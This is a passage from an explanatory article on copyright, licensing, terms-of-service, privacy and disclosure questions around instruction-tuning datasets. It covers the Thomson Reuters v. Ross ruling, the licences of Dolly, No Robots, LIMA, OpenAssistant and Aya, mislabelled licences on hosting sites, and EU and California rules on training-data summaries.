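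It isn't clear how far the decision applies to chatbots. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system wasn't generative AI, because it returned existing passages rather than writing new ones. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other AI cases to test the decision's reasoning almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) defends the ruling. It was published by the Copyright Alliance, which also filed a brief for Thomson Reuters. However, two trial judges in California ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training language models. The judge in Meta's case ruled this way largely because the authors had not shown harm to their market.

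The model's purpose will probably matter a lot. If a company has its annotators paraphrase a rival's tax guide and then sells a chatbot that answers tax questions, it is in much the same position as Ross. A company that trains a general assistant on the same pairs has a better argument, but a court could still find that the assistant competes with the guide.

The infringing text in this case was in the questions, while the answers were free for anyone to use, so a reviewer who checked only the responses for copied passages would have missed it. Masking the prompts during training wouldn't have prevented the infringement, because the lawyers had already copied the headnotes when they wrote the memos. Using a contractor didn't protect Ross either, and Ross didn't dispute on appeal that it was responsible for what LegalEase and its subcontractor had done.

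### Terms of release

The owner of a collection can decide what others may do with it. Permissive licences allow almost any use, share-alike licences require adapted works to carry the same terms, and non-commercial licences forbid commercial use.

| Collection | Licence | Commercial use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | CC BY-SA 3.0 | yes | credit the source; share adaptations on the same terms |
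| No Robots | CC BY-NC 4.0 | no | credit the source |
| LIMA | CC BY-NC-SA, or stricter where a source requires it | no | credit the source; share adaptations on the same terms |
| OpenAssistant | Apache 2.0 | yes | keep the notices; mark changed files |
| Aya | Apache 2.0 | yes | keep the notices; mark changed files |

The licences that start with CC come from Creative Commons, an organisation that writes standard terms for sharing creative work. Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence originally written for software.

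Dolly's licence permits use for any purpose, "whether academic or commercial", according to TensorFlow's catalogue. Databricks owned what its employees wrote, if their contracts provided for this, and could have released it under a permissive licence. But some prompts include passages from Wikipedia, whose text was under the same share-alike licence at the time. Databricks wrote in its description of the model that, as far as it knew, the data contained no "intellectual property". This can't be literally true, because Wikipedia's writers keep their copyright and only license the text. Databricks presumably meant that it had included nothing without permission.

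One licence for a whole collection can hide differences between its parts. LIMA's Stack Exchange answers come from sites that allow commercial use on share-alike terms, while wikiHow doesn't allow commercial use. Reddit's users license their stories to Reddit, but not to the public. The researchers could freely choose the terms only for the responses they wrote themselves.

### Merging three collections

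If a university group wants to combine Dolly, OpenAssistant and No Robots, the rules depend mainly on whether it changes the pairs and whether it charges for them.

| What the group publishes | Allowed? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| All three, unchanged, as a free download | yes | each pair keeps its original licence |
| The same download, for a fee | no | No Robots forbids commercial use |
| New dialogues that mix Dolly and OpenAssistant text | yes | share-alike, with OpenAssistant's notices |
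| New dialogues that mix Dolly and No Robots text | no | the two licences conflict |

The free download is allowed because Creative Commons treats a set of separate works as a collection, and the share-alike condition on one work doesn't extend to the others. Converting the files to a common format or shuffling the pairs probably doesn't change this. But the group should label every pair with its source and licence so that anyone who downloads the merged file can tell which pairs a company may use.

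In the last case, suppose the group takes a Dolly pair that summarises a Wikipedia passage and adds paragraphs from No Robots to the response. Dolly's licence requires the group to let everyone use the new response commercially, but No Robots' licence doesn't let the group give that permission. Publishing the response for free doesn't resolve the conflict, so the group would have to ask one of the owners for different terms.

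A company training a commercial model would normally leave out No Robots. It could publish the other two collections together, unchanged and with their licences attached, and could even charge a fee.

### Does the model inherit the licence?

Whether a model trained on share-alike pairs must itself be share-alike is disputed. The licence's conditions apply only to uses that need the copyright owner's permission. If training is fair use in the United States, or falls under the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining, a developer doesn't need the licence to train and so isn't bound by its conditions. By the same argument, a company could train on No Robots despite its non-commercial terms. But a company that relies on this argument risks a court rejecting it, and the Third Circuit's decision increases that risk for a product that competes with the source.

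If training does need permission, a court would also have to decide whether the finished model contains a copy or an adaptation of the pairs. Two European courts came to different conclusions in November 2025. In a case against OpenAI, a Munich court held that a model contained copies of song lyrics it had memorised. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures used to train it. The Munich approach would matter most for pairs that a model can repeat word for word. Such repetition is more likely if a developer trains the model many times on a small collection.

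Databricks released the Dolly 2.0 model under the MIT licence, which has no share-alike condition, so it evidently didn't think the model had inherited the terms of the data. It could waive the share-alike condition for its employees' writing, which it owned, but not for the passages from Wikipedia.

### When an annotator pastes in a chatbot's answer

AI companies' terms of service add a restriction separate from copyright. OpenAI's terms give users whatever rights the company has in the output but forbid using it to develop competing models, which is why Databricks replaced Dolly's first training set. Commissioning human writing may not avoid the problem, because some annotators use chatbots even when the guidelines forbid it.

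Suppose an annotator pastes 50 answers from their ChatGPT account into a project and assigns the copyright in them to the developer. The annotator has probably broken OpenAI's terms and certainly broken the project's rules. The developer's position is less clear, because a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and the developer didn't request these answers from OpenAI. The developer may have accepted similar terms for its own account, but those mainly cover the output it receives itself. OpenAI would have a stronger case if the developer knowingly used the pasted answers. Someone who later downloads the published collection has even less connection to the annotator's agreement with OpenAI.

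The developer may also have paid for a copyright that doesn't exist. In 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that American copyright requires a human author. If the annotator only typed a prompt and pasted in the result, there is probably no copyright to assign, and the developer couldn't use copyright to stop a competitor from copying those 50 answers or to enforce a share-alike or non-commercial condition on them.

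Developers can require annotators and data companies to promise that the work is their own and to pay for any loss if it isn't. This is useful against a large supplier, but a freelancer who earned a few hundred dollars can't cover the cost of retraining a model. The terms for training on a model's output also vary. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model's output to improve other language models, while the licence for Llama 3.1 allows this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". DeepSeek explicitly allows training on the output of R1. A project that lets annotators edit drafts from a model with suitable terms therefore faces less legal risk than one that forbids chatbots but unknowingly receives ChatGPT's answers.

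### Missing and wrong licences

Most people check a collection's licence on the site where they download it, but the licence listed there is often wrong. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, Databricks' page lists Dolly's licence as CC BY-SA 3.0. A copy of the pairs uploaded there by another group was tagged CC BY 3.0, which lacks the share-alike condition. A developer who found the copy first could have combined the pairs with other text and published the result on terms that Databricks never offered.

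The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, measured how common such problems were. In an audit first published in 2023, the group traced more than 1,800 fine-tuning datasets to their original sources and compared the licences there with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences compared were in a different use category from the creator's licence, often a more permissive one. By checking papers and original repositories, the group reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30%.

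These figures describe the sites in 2023, and people can correct the labels. They also give each dataset equal weight, regardless of its popularity. The owner of a dataset keeps all rights by default, so a missing licence doesn't mean that the dataset is free to use.

A follow-up in December 2024 covered nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video, but it did not retest the hosting sites' labels, so it doesn't show whether they have improved. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences themselves, but more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources with non-commercial restrictions, so even a correct label may not be enough. LIMA deals with this openly by letting a source's stricter terms override its own licence, but users must still work out which pairs are affected.

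### The writers' personal data

A copyright licence doesn't give anyone permission to use personal data. Instruction pairs can reveal personal information about their writers and the people they mention. An annotator who answers a question about grief from experience may reveal a family member's illness. Projects may also hold names, addresses, payment details and keystroke records, which should not be released publicly.

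Databricks wrote that, to its knowledge, Dolly contained no identifying information about people who weren't public figures. OpenAssistant and Aya published a code for each contributor instead of a name. The codes let researchers count how many pairs each person wrote, which is how people outside Aya know that one volunteer wrote all the Zulu pairs. But the codes also link everything a person wrote, so a small clue in one pair could identify the writer of all the others. Someone who knows which Zulu speaker took part could attribute all the Zulu pairs to that person.

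Under the EU's data protection law, coded data still count as personal if someone can reasonably link them to an individual. People can often ask for their data to be deleted, but a project can remove a contributor's messages only from its own copy, not from those that others have downloaded. Removing what a trained model has learned from the messages is much harder than deleting a file. It is therefore much better to look for personal details before release, and to tell contributors in advance that publication is practically irreversible.

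### What developers must disclose

The EU and California both require some AI developers to publish information about their training data, including fine-tuning data, but neither requires them to publish the pairs themselves.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary must cover public datasets, privately obtained data, text from websites, users' data and synthetic data, at every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, for new models, and providers of models already on the market then have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

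Instruction data may barely appear in such a summary. Providers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that they used. Dolly's file is 13.1 megabytes, so a provider would have to name it only if the provider used less than about 437 megabytes of public text in total, and large models train on many terabytes. Data from paid annotators may get only a general description, even if that data largely determines how the model behaves.

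Companies that fine-tune someone else's model usually don't have to publish a summary. The Commission's guidelines treat them as providers only if their changes use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and supervised fine-tuning rarely comes close to that.

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation of the training data for generative AI systems that they offer to Californians and that were released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The law counts fine-tuning as training, and a company can become a developer by fine-tuning an existing system if that materially changes its performance. It has exceptions for uses such as security and national defence.

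The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets, with these details among others:

- their sources or owners
- the approximate number of data points and a description of their types
- whether they include material under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- when the data were collected and first used
- whether the developer used synthetic data

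A company that commissioned 20,000 pairs could therefore write that it bought between 10,000 and 50,000 questions and answers from a data supplier in 2026, some under copyright and a few containing personal information. A reader would learn that people were paid to write them, but not who the writers were, what guidelines they followed or how often reviewers disagreed. In its answer about synthetic data, the company could also state in good faith that people wrote every pair, and be wrong because annotators had secretly pasted in chatbot text.
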